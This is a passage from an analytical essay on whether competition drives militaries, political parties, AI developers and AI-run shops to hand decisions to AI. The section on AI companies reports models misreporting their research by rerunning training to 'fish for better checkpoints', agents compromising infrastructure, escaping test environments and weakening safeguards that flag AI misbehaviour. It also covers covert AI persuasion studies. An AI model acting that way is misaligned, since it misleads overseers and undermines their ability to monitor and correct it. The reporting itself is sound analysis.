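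Nine states have nuclear weapons, and two of them have most of the warheads, so an agreement between a few leaders can cover most of the danger. But such agreements can't be the main reason for restraint, because the United States and the Soviet Union kept people in charge of nuclear launch for decades without any agreement to do so.

The consequences of a mistake explain more. A state that launches by accident can expect to be destroyed in return, so it bears the loss itself. Like a firm with full liability in the $2 check example, it has a strong reason to keep its reviewers whatever its rivals do.

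Speed also brings little advantage to a state that can retaliate later, for example from a submarine that can stay hidden at sea and fire hours or days after an attack. A rival's decision to automate wouldn't change this. If Russia removed the officers from Perimeter, the United States would be in more danger from Russian errors, but it would not have to copy Russia to keep its own deterrent. This differs from most of the arms races that the competition argument describes, in which one side's advance gives the other a reason to follow.

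There is also a domestic reason. Thorbecke observes that the Chinese leadership is preoccupied with control and has little incentive to deploy autonomous machines that could threaten the party's hold on power. Any ruler would presumably be just as reluctant to deploy a machine that could start a nuclear war.

Minutes would matter much more if new sensors made submarines easy to find, or if a state came to rely on launching its missiles before incoming ones landed. Commitments about who makes the final launch decision would then protect less than they seem to, because the warning system would in effect determine that decision.

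Hardly any of this applies to targeting. Dozens of states and armed groups can build or buy drones, and copying software is far easier than making a warhead. The people killed by a targeting error are seldom the ones who decided how carefully to check, although a Patriot crew that shoots down a friendly jet does kill people on its own side.

Speed matters more for some targets than for others. A missile will arrive, and a tank may drive off, before an officer can finish reviewing it as a target. But a building, such as a suspect's home, will usually still be there half an hour later. Much of the targeting in Gaza and Iran concerned fixed sites. Armies could accept a minimum review time for such targets without losing much military advantage, even if they left missile defence to machines.

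### The six tests

The timing of delegation in Ukraine fits the claim, because guidance software spread after jamming had begun to defeat piloted drones. The timing fits less well for Maven, which began as a way to get through a backlog of video, although its founders had rivals in mind. Perimeter also followed a threat, but it mainly delegated authority to other people.

More intense competition has not consistently produced more delegation to software. Ukraine and Russia, which are fighting for territory every day, let software steer weapons. But Israel and the United States delegated much of the work of finding targets, though their opponents were far weaker and had no comparable systems. Nuclear deterrence involves the least delegation, even though defeat there would be worst. Competition seems to increase delegation mainly where it makes a delay of seconds matter.

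If Bondar's figures are anywhere near right, an army that refused terminal guidance would need about five times as many drones for the same number of hits. That is some of the strongest evidence for the fourth premise in any of these cases, though an army could avoid part of this disadvantage by using fibre-optic cables. No comparable evidence exists for Gaza or Iran, where slower reviews might have meant fewer strikes without changing who won. Nuclear states have kept people in charge of launch without any observable disadvantage.

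Delegation in targeting has deepened. In 2017 Maven sorted video, and by 2026 it was ranking targets for a bombing campaign. The formal level of delegation rose only from 1 to 2, but the real level can approach 4 when reviews are short. Maven left officers their rank and their right to approve, so the British navy's slowness to adopt aircraft carriers, Horowitz's example of resistance to new methods, is a poor guide here. People have kept control of nuclear launch in the forty years since Perimeter went on duty.

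No modern army has gone back to choosing targets without software, so there is no direct test of reversal. The closest case is the dispute with Anthropic. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and American forces were using it over Iran the next day. The department could replace the model, and it responded by signing up other suppliers rather than rehiring the 2,000 people whose work Maven had taken over. The United States ended its permanent airborne nuclear command flights in 1990 and suffered no harm, but its rivalry with the Soviet Union had eased by then.

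Elected leaders and generals still decide whom to fight and what counts as victory. In Abraham's account, people also set the score at which someone became a suspect, and lowering it made the list of suspects longer. The most serious challenge to a government's control over its aims came from a supplier. A model that refuses certain tasks limits what an army can do, and Hegseth treated that as a danger to the state. He and Amodei both wanted people to set the limits, but they disagreed about which of them should do it.

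## Political parties and election campaigns

Political parties find out on a known date whether they have beaten their rivals, and those that lose may also lose control of the government. Eisenpress (2024) predicts in *Gradual AI Disempowerment* that "[p]arties that effectively leverage AI will win elections. Laggards will lose." Campaigns already use AI to choose which voters to contact. Eisenpress expects AI to later shape party platforms and influence who becomes a candidate.

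The prediction could be right about how parties campaign but wrong about who runs them. A party might win votes with AI-written leaflets while its members still chose its leader and programme.

### Which decisions parties have handed over

A party has to decide what to say, where to spend its money, whom to put forward and what it would do in government.

| Decision | What software does in ordinary parties | Level of delegation |
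|---|---|---|
| Message | Drafts text and makes images or video, which staff choose whether to publish | None |
| Audience for an online advertisement | Picks individual viewers from the group that the campaign has chosen | 4 |
| Where to campaign | Recommends places to advertise and hold events | 2 |
| Candidates | Answers voters' questions about them | 1 |
| Programme | Summarises opinion and drafts text | 1 at most |

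The level 4 entry is easy to overlook because the software belongs to the advertising platform. For *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), Muhammad Ali and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements for American presidential candidates of both parties and aimed them at the same audiences. Facebook's software showed each advertisement mainly to people who probably agreed with it already, and charged more to reach the others. A campaign that wanted to win over opponents could therefore end up talking to its own supporters.

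Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign used a program called Ada to help plan its strategy. According to The Washington Post, Ada ran 400,000 simulations of the race a day and recommended where to send the candidate and buy television time. It apparently underestimated the risk of losing Michigan and Wisconsin, which Clinton narrowly lost to an opponent with a smaller data operation. One defeat doesn't prove that Ada's advice was bad overall, but it weighs against the idea that the party with the better software wins.

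Software has played a much smaller role in choosing candidates. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* proposes chatbots that inform primary voters, who would still choose the candidates.

### Campaign technology after defeat

The political scientists Rachel Gibson and Andrea Römmele asked in 2001 why some parties adopted professional campaign methods, such as hired consultants and constant polling, sooner than others in the same country. They proposed that a party is more likely to adopt these methods if it cares mainly about winning votes, has money and a strong central leadership, and is on the political right. They argued that a shock, above all a bad defeat, usually sets off the change. This supports the claim that competition pushes parties to change, except that a party that cares more about its principles or its members than about votes may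 lose and still not change.

American parties have since behaved much as Gibson and Römmele expected. Daniel Kreiss, who studies political communication, describes in *Prototype Politics* (2016) how the Democrats lost in 2004 to Republicans with better voter data, then built a national voter database that Barack Obama's campaign used in 2008. After losing again in 2012, when a Republican system for tracking turnout broke down on election day, the Republicans invested heavily in data. Kreiss emphasises that after a defeat, party officials have to agree on why they lost, then find people with the right skills, many of whom learned them in earlier campaigns.

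In both cases the party that had fallen behind survived to rebuild, and it gave more authority to human data analysts. The advantage at stake may also have been small. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and concluded that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, about zero effect on whom Americans choose in general elections. Campaigns have had more success getting supporters to vote.

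### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns hardly used AI-generated advertisements in 2024. In the November 2026 midterm elections, they spent $187 million promoting them, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

| Date of count | Spending | Share of ads from the Republican side | Share of ads with an AI disclaimer |
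|---|---|---|---|
| May | about $20 million | 70% | 48% |
| Early September | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| October | $137 million | over 80% | under 30% |
| November | $187 million | 90% | no figure |

The first two rows come from *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), both by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. The October figures come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) and Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). The counts may not be strictly comparable, and all of them probably miss ads in which the AI was hard to spot.

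These sums mostly paid for airtime, so they don't measure how much work AI did, let alone how many decisions it made. They would also be less than 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion in political advertising that the tracking firm AdImpact had projected for the whole election cycle.

Republicans used AI to show opponents beside figures such as Hillary Clinton and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times report that Political Wire quotes. Campaigns could already hire video editors to do something similar, but AI made the job cheaper and the result more lifelike. Strategists still chose the opponent, the line of attack and the target voters.

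Democrats mostly avoided fabricated attack videos, betting that voters would dislike them, according to Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). They then won the House and the Senate. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that Republican strategists still thought campaigns had a lot to try.

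The result can't show whether the advertisements worked. *The 5 worst campaigns of the 2026 midterms* (McFall, 2026) notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and forecasts had already pointed to a Democratic win. The Republicans might have done even worse without AI, but they used more of it and still lost, contrary to a simple reading of Eisenpress's prediction.

Disclosure rules had little visible effect. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on the websites, emails and social media posts of 12,977 American candidates from 2023 to 2025. AI-generated material increased, and campaigns often didn't disclose it. Twenty-six states had passed laws on deceptive AI content in elections. Candidates for federal office in those states used modestly less AI than candidates elsewhere, but candidates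 in state and city races used as much. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, so much of the AI-generated material was probably legal. OPB (2026) reports that Oregon has begun to test its law by investigating Jonathan Lockwood, who used AI videos heavily in a congressional primary and lost.

### How far AI conversation changes minds

A chatbot that talks to voters would take over more of a campaign's work than a video generator does, because it chooses what to say without human approval. In the experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to load the conversation with facts moved it by 10.6. Information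 about the individual voter added less than half a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

People change their minds less about candidates. In an experiment with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a chatbot raised support for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) compares this with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage, because viewers can ignore an advertisement, whereas the participants had agreed to a conversation and, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

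AI has also persuaded people more effectively than skilled debaters have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

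This experiment is good evidence for the premise that human review reduces AI's advantage. A campaign worker would need more than a minute to read a 294-word reply before approving it, and by then some voters would have left. To get the full benefit, a campaign would have to let the chatbot reply without approval and check samples later, which is level 4. But the experiment limited length as well as speed, so it doesn't show how much a delay alone would reduce the advantage.

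Chatbots can also get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Signing a petition takes less effort than voting, but older campaign methods have worked best at raising turnout, so the chatbots' effect on action may matter more to a party than their effect on opinions.

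All these researchers paid people to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For one group, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation on the subject with another group. The effects on support for a $1,500 monthly payment were about 1 percentage point in the first group, which could be due to chance, and 21 points in the second. Four in ten users in the first group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic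 topics.

The main difficulty for a party is therefore getting people to talk. Suppose 2% of voters agree to a conversation and it works as well as the open one did. Support would rise by about 0.4 points, enough to decide only a very close vote. The rise would probably be smaller in a contest between well-known candidates. If the other side did the same, the effects would roughly cancel out, and neither side could safely stop. That would put pressure on parties to delegate conversations to chatbots, but not the choice of policies the chatbots defend.

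### AI leaders and an AI minister

A few politicians have nominally put AI in charge. The Danish artist Asker Bryld Staunæs and his collaborators founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 to represent the roughly 20% of Danes who don't vote. Its leader was a chatbot, Leader Lars, trained on the writings of Danish fringe parties. The human members promised to carry out the AI's programme, which on paper is level 5 delegation. The programme included a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average wage. But the party needed about 20,000 signatures to stand in that year's general election and had about a dozen a few weeks before the vote. It didn't reach the ballot and has continued mainly as an art project.

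Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, turned to AI after its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, resigned in 2025. It had just failed to win a seat in elections for Tokyo's assembly and the upper house of parliament. The new leader, Koki Okumura, a doctoral student, announced that an AI would lead the party and he would be its assistant. The AI was to help decide how to share out the party's resources but would not direct members' political activities. At the time, the party had not decided how or when it would start using the AI. The announcement followed a defeat, as Gibson and Römmele would expect, but no rival had beaten the party by having an AI leader.

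Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appeared to go further in September 2025, when he presented Diella as a minister. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's website for public services. Rama said it would take over decisions on public contracts and make them free of corruption, which has long been an obstacle to Albania's joining the European Union. The government didn't explain who would be able to overrule it. Under the constitution, ministers are expected to be people, as directors usually are under company law, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The people who build and run such a system could still be corrupt, and in December a court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders.

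Rama's Socialists had won a parliamentary majority four months before he appointed Diella, so electoral defeat didn't force the appointment. It looks more like an attempt to gain legitimacy with voters and the EU. In all three cases, people created the AI's post and could abolish it without losing anything they needed to govern or campaign.

### Why losing parties survive and may avoid visible delegation

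A party that loses an election usually keeps some seats, donors and loyal voters. In many countries it also keeps public funding. Britain's Labour Party lost four general elections in a row from 1979 to 1992, then won by a landslide in 1997. Voters tire of governments, so the opposition can recover partly by waiting. American electoral rules protect the two main parties further, because a new party that takes votes from one of them tends to help the other.

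Parties sometimes collapse. Italy's Christian Democrats, who had dominated governments for more than four decades, broke up in 1994 after a corruption scandal. Losing its supporters' trust can therefore threaten a party more than using last year's campaign methods.

Visible delegation might damage that trust. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain. Respondents read about a campaign that disagreed with them on an issue they cared about and would contact them through either a person or a chatbot. The chatbot lowered opinions of the organisation behind the campaign by about half a point on a seven-point scale, but it did not make people less willing to talk.

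Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found no such penalty for real parties. Across three studies with more than 7,600 Americans, people strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI, but learning that the Democrats or the Republicans had deceived voters this way didn't significantly lower their opinion of the party. The campaign in the later study had no party name, so respondents had no party loyalty or dislike to outweigh their reaction to the chatbot. Attack videos may therefore do little harm to voters' opinion of an established party that uses them.

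Neither study covered a party that lets AI choose its policies. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a chatbot make every decision. He won 327 of about 11,000 votes, though most unknown candidates do badly.

Many party members pay fees and knock on doors because they want a say in who leads the party and what it stands for, so they have their own reason to object to AI making those decisions. If AI did make them, the party would spend less on meetings but might lose the volunteers it needs to fight elections.

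### The six tests

The timing of earlier innovations fits the claim, because American parties built data operations after losing to rivals with better ones. AI advertising fits the claim poorly, because it came mostly from Republicans, who had won in 2024, when hardly anyone used it.

There is little evidence on whether more intense competition leads campaigns to use more AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers used more AI material than incumbents, who are usually less at risk of losing. But challengers also tend to have less money, so they may have used AI because it was cheap.

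Parties that refuse to use AI have so far suffered no visible disadvantage. The Democrats used far fewer AI advertisements than their opponents and won, though probably for other reasons. This could change if parties found a way to get many voters to talk to persuasive chatbots.

The choice of who sees an online advertisement has been at depth level 4 for years. Strategy was at level 2 by 2016, when Clinton's staff used Ada, and no major party is known to have gone further. Depth has barely increased for candidates and programmes.

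In October 2025 Meta and Google stopped selling political advertisements in the European Union because of new transparency rules. Parties there lost the software that had picked their audiences, but so did their rivals, so none fell behind by giving it up. This is only a partial test of whether parties can stop relying on such software, because the platforms' software still determines who sees their unpaid posts.

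Party leaders, members and primary voters still set parties' goals. A party that cared only about winning could ask an AI which programme would attract the most votes, then adopt that programme. Politicians have long used opinion polls in much the same way, and party members have reason to replace those who follow polls too closely.

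## AI companies that hand research to their own models

If competition pushes organisations to delegate decisions to AI, the effects should appear early at the companies that develop the most capable models. A political party that loses an election has years to rebuild, but these companies have much less time to recover from falling behind, because the leading American ones are rarely more than a few months apart. They also get the best models before anyone else and employ the people who know how to fix them.

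These companies spend heavily to keep up. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports in its list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year, and OpenAI's is tripling.

These companies delegate some of the work of developing their next model to their current ones. A better model can speed up research, so the model after it arrives sooner. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement when AI runs it with little human help. A company that refused to delegate this work could fall further behind each year, so refusing might be a greater disadvantage here than in other industries.

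### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic reported in a securities filing of October 2026 that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, as Anthropic conceded earlier in the year, when the increase in code was only eightfold. Tokenfeed reports that a survey of 130 employees at the time put the productivity gain at about four times, and that the company thought the true figure was lower. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not yet believe in August that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

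METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the question inside Anthropic from August to October, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This rough doubling accompanied a 45-fold rise in code. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

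Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. Competition therefore makes it harder for the public to learn how much research these companies have handed to their models.

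Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that AI led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind these figures, and they may overrate AI's contribution. But a constant bias could not explain so large an increase, so the share has almost certainly grown, even if its exact size is uncertain.

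OpenAI measures how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the company grouped tasks by how long a person would have needed. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) used an updated method. The table gives the main November results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

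| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing the code that runs finished models for users | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. That alone could produce an increase of this size. Suppose agents complete 80% of debugging jobs and 10% of design jobs, and never improve. If debugging grows from a fifth of their work to half, their overall success rate rises from 24% to 45%. But researchers who come to trust agents may also give them harder jobs, which would make the figures understate any improvement. The September figures also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. If most of those were failures, the true success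 rates were lower.

### Which decisions people still make

The companies don't report their work by level of delegation, but their descriptions allow a rough classification.

| Work | What AI does | Level of delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Production code | Writes most of it, and people review it | 3 |
| Monitoring a training run | Looks for faults | 1 if it reports a fault, 4 if it also fixes it |
| A well-defined experiment | Writes the code, runs it and analyses the results | 4 when nobody intervenes |
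| The next step in a project | Proposes what to try | 2 |
| Research priorities | Helps a little with planning | 1 at most |
| Whether to train, pause or release a model | Helps to produce test results | 1 |

The real level for code may be higher than 3. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, so staff build tools to keep track of the agents instead. This is good evidence for the premise that human review uses up part of AI's advantage.

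At OpenAI, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report still needed at least one human intervention. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says people set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude could do more of the company's research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its proposal beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% the previous November. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that these points came just before the researcher took a wrong turn. A wrong choice is easier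 to beat, so the result probably overstates how well Claude would do in ordinary research. Anthropic also said that Claude had not yet shown the taste to choose which problems matter most.

### Whether models can invent a training method

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe Epoch AI's test of whether models could carry out a research project from first idea to final result. Epoch AI asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a way of improving a model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper describing that method.

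On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training down, and some of its improvement came from changes outside the rules of the task. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put its gain at 15% of the human one, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs until random variation gave them a higher score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them at all. A laboratory that believed these write-ups would waste computing power on a useless method. Because it would bear that loss itself, it has a strong reason to keep checking, like the fully liable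 firm in the $2 example.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method in training. They still didn't fully match it, which suggests that agents had trouble both inventing ideas and carrying them out. But this was a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

Other tests of open-ended work have had similar results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a July 2026 study in which agents had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of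 an employee.

These findings are compatible with the companies' figures. Agents can finish many tasks a researcher has defined, but people still have to decide which tasks are worth doing and whether the answers are sound.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that its training ran on after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of that fall by moving computing to other models. A company can therefore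 hold back one model without slowing its research nearly as much.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its November report *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

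Anthropic then delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without an incident forcing it to. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reason, which was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) presents Amodei's essay as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown.

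The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind its rivals. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the group calls the essay a step in the right direction but wants governments and companies to go much further. It recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

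As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. This is the only one of these measures that directly limits delegation, since the others mainly limit what a company trains or sells. The wait probably slows research only a little for now. If Anthropic has a new model every ten weeks, and each makes research 10% faster than the last, using the old model for two more weeks loses about a day and a half of work per model, or roughly a week a year. The loss would be larger if each new model sped up research by much more.

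### What the safety policies say about rivals

Both companies have written policies on what to do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. From October 2024, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without similar ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

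OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Its new policy separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company still promised to delay development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead.

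Anthropic weakened its written commitment to stop and gave competition as the reason. This is some of the clearest evidence for the pressure claim at these companies, and it fits Dan Hendrycks's prediction that companies would remove checks on AI to keep up with rivals.

Their language became firmer again later in the year. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic favoured giving the world a way to slow or temporarily halt the development of the most advanced AI. OpenAI wrote in September that it would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, and mentioned no exception for rivals. In November it introduced a review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by staff, and again before release. Amodei still considers a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But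 he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Whether the companies could hold back for longer

On a hopeful reading, the pauses show that companies can refuse to race. Anthropic delayed its next model without knowing whether its rivals would wait, and OpenAI gave up a planned release. Amodei also argues that competition can reward caution. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. If he is right, a company that removes its safeguards to move faster may lose some of the people it needs to compete.

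The pauses lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, too short for a company to lose its place among the leaders. Anthropic also had one of the two models at the top of Epoch AI's capability ranking when it announced the delay, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company that was already falling behind would do.

The length of a pause doesn't necessarily show how much competition influenced it, though. If engineers need 11 days to repair a test environment, a monopolist might also resume work after 11 days. The law, as well as conscience, may make companies cautious. EconoTimes reports that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments. A company that expects such lawsuits bears more of the cost of its mistakes, so it has more reason to stop and fix them.

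The two companies' behaviour over the next year should be more informative. Anthropic has set a higher standard of security and alignment for its next model. If it hasn't met that standard in January and keeps waiting while a rival pulls ahead, it will show that it can refuse under pressure. If it lowers the standard or starts training anyway, the sceptics will have the better case. The 14-day wait is a similar test, because it will set a company back further if AI does more of the research. A company would be resisting competition if it lengthened the wait as its models improved, and giving in if it ended the experiment because a rival had skipped it. It would also help to know whether a company leaves computing power idle during a pause or moves it to other models, as OpenAI largely did in August.

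Independent evaluators would need enough access to tell these outcomes apart. Amodei proposes a law that would place them inside companies, set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier development. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also lists OpenAI among the supporters of pacing. A company under competitive pressure has reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone, but a large company may also benefit from rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

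### The six tests

The timing of delegation is hard to interpret because these companies would use their own models even without rivals. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it hopes automating research will make AI cheaper and help solve alignment. In its research organisation, agents' total working time overtook people's only in June 2026, as the agents became more capable. Their improved ability explains that date at least as well as a rival's lead does.

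AI developers compete fiercely and delegate far more work to AI than most businesses do, as the intensity test requires. But they also have better tools, more computing power and staff who understand the models, any of which could explain the difference. A fairer comparison would be with a university laboratory that had the same models and budget but less to lose by falling behind.

A company that refused to use AI at all would probably fall far behind. If METR's central estimates are right, a company that matched Anthropic in everything except its use of AI would need a year to make the progress Anthropic makes in about seven months. The leading companies are a few months apart, so it would soon drop out of the leading group. Even with METR's lower figure of 1.3, it would fall about two months behind in a year. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree that agents matter this much. Asked a hypothetical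 question, the median researcher said they would rather give up 30% of the team's computing or 40% of its staff than lose the best coding agents.

Depth has increased faster than in the other cases. Agents that mainly wrote code in January were doing more troubleshooting and monitoring by August, and they finished a larger share of longer tasks alone. So far, though, they have gained authority mostly over how to carry out research, and much less over what to research.

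Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has gone back to research without AI, so the pauses are only indirect evidence of whether a company could. OpenAI stopped part of its training twice and still released one of the two leading models in November. But its researchers could keep using agents for other work, so this doesn't show how the company would do without them. If Claude writes nine tenths of Anthropic's new code, the company's engineers may in time find it hard to maintain that code without Claude, and taking the work back would then delay the company by more than a few weeks.

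People still set both companies' goals and decide whether to train and release a model. But agents also work on the systems that people use to supervise them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. OpenAI found this and published an incident report in October. If agents did the same without anyone noticing, people could lose the ability to take back decisions they had never meant to hand over permanently.

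## Businesses run by an AI agent

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people still decide what to research and which models to release. In a few shops and cafés, an AI agent has made most of the decisions since they opened, while people do the physical work. These businesses are closer to a merger with AI than any other existing organisation, though their owners can close them whenever they like.

### Project Vend

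In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, let Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. This was mostly level 4 delegation. Its instructions set profit as the goal. Andon Labs staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesaler without telling Claude.

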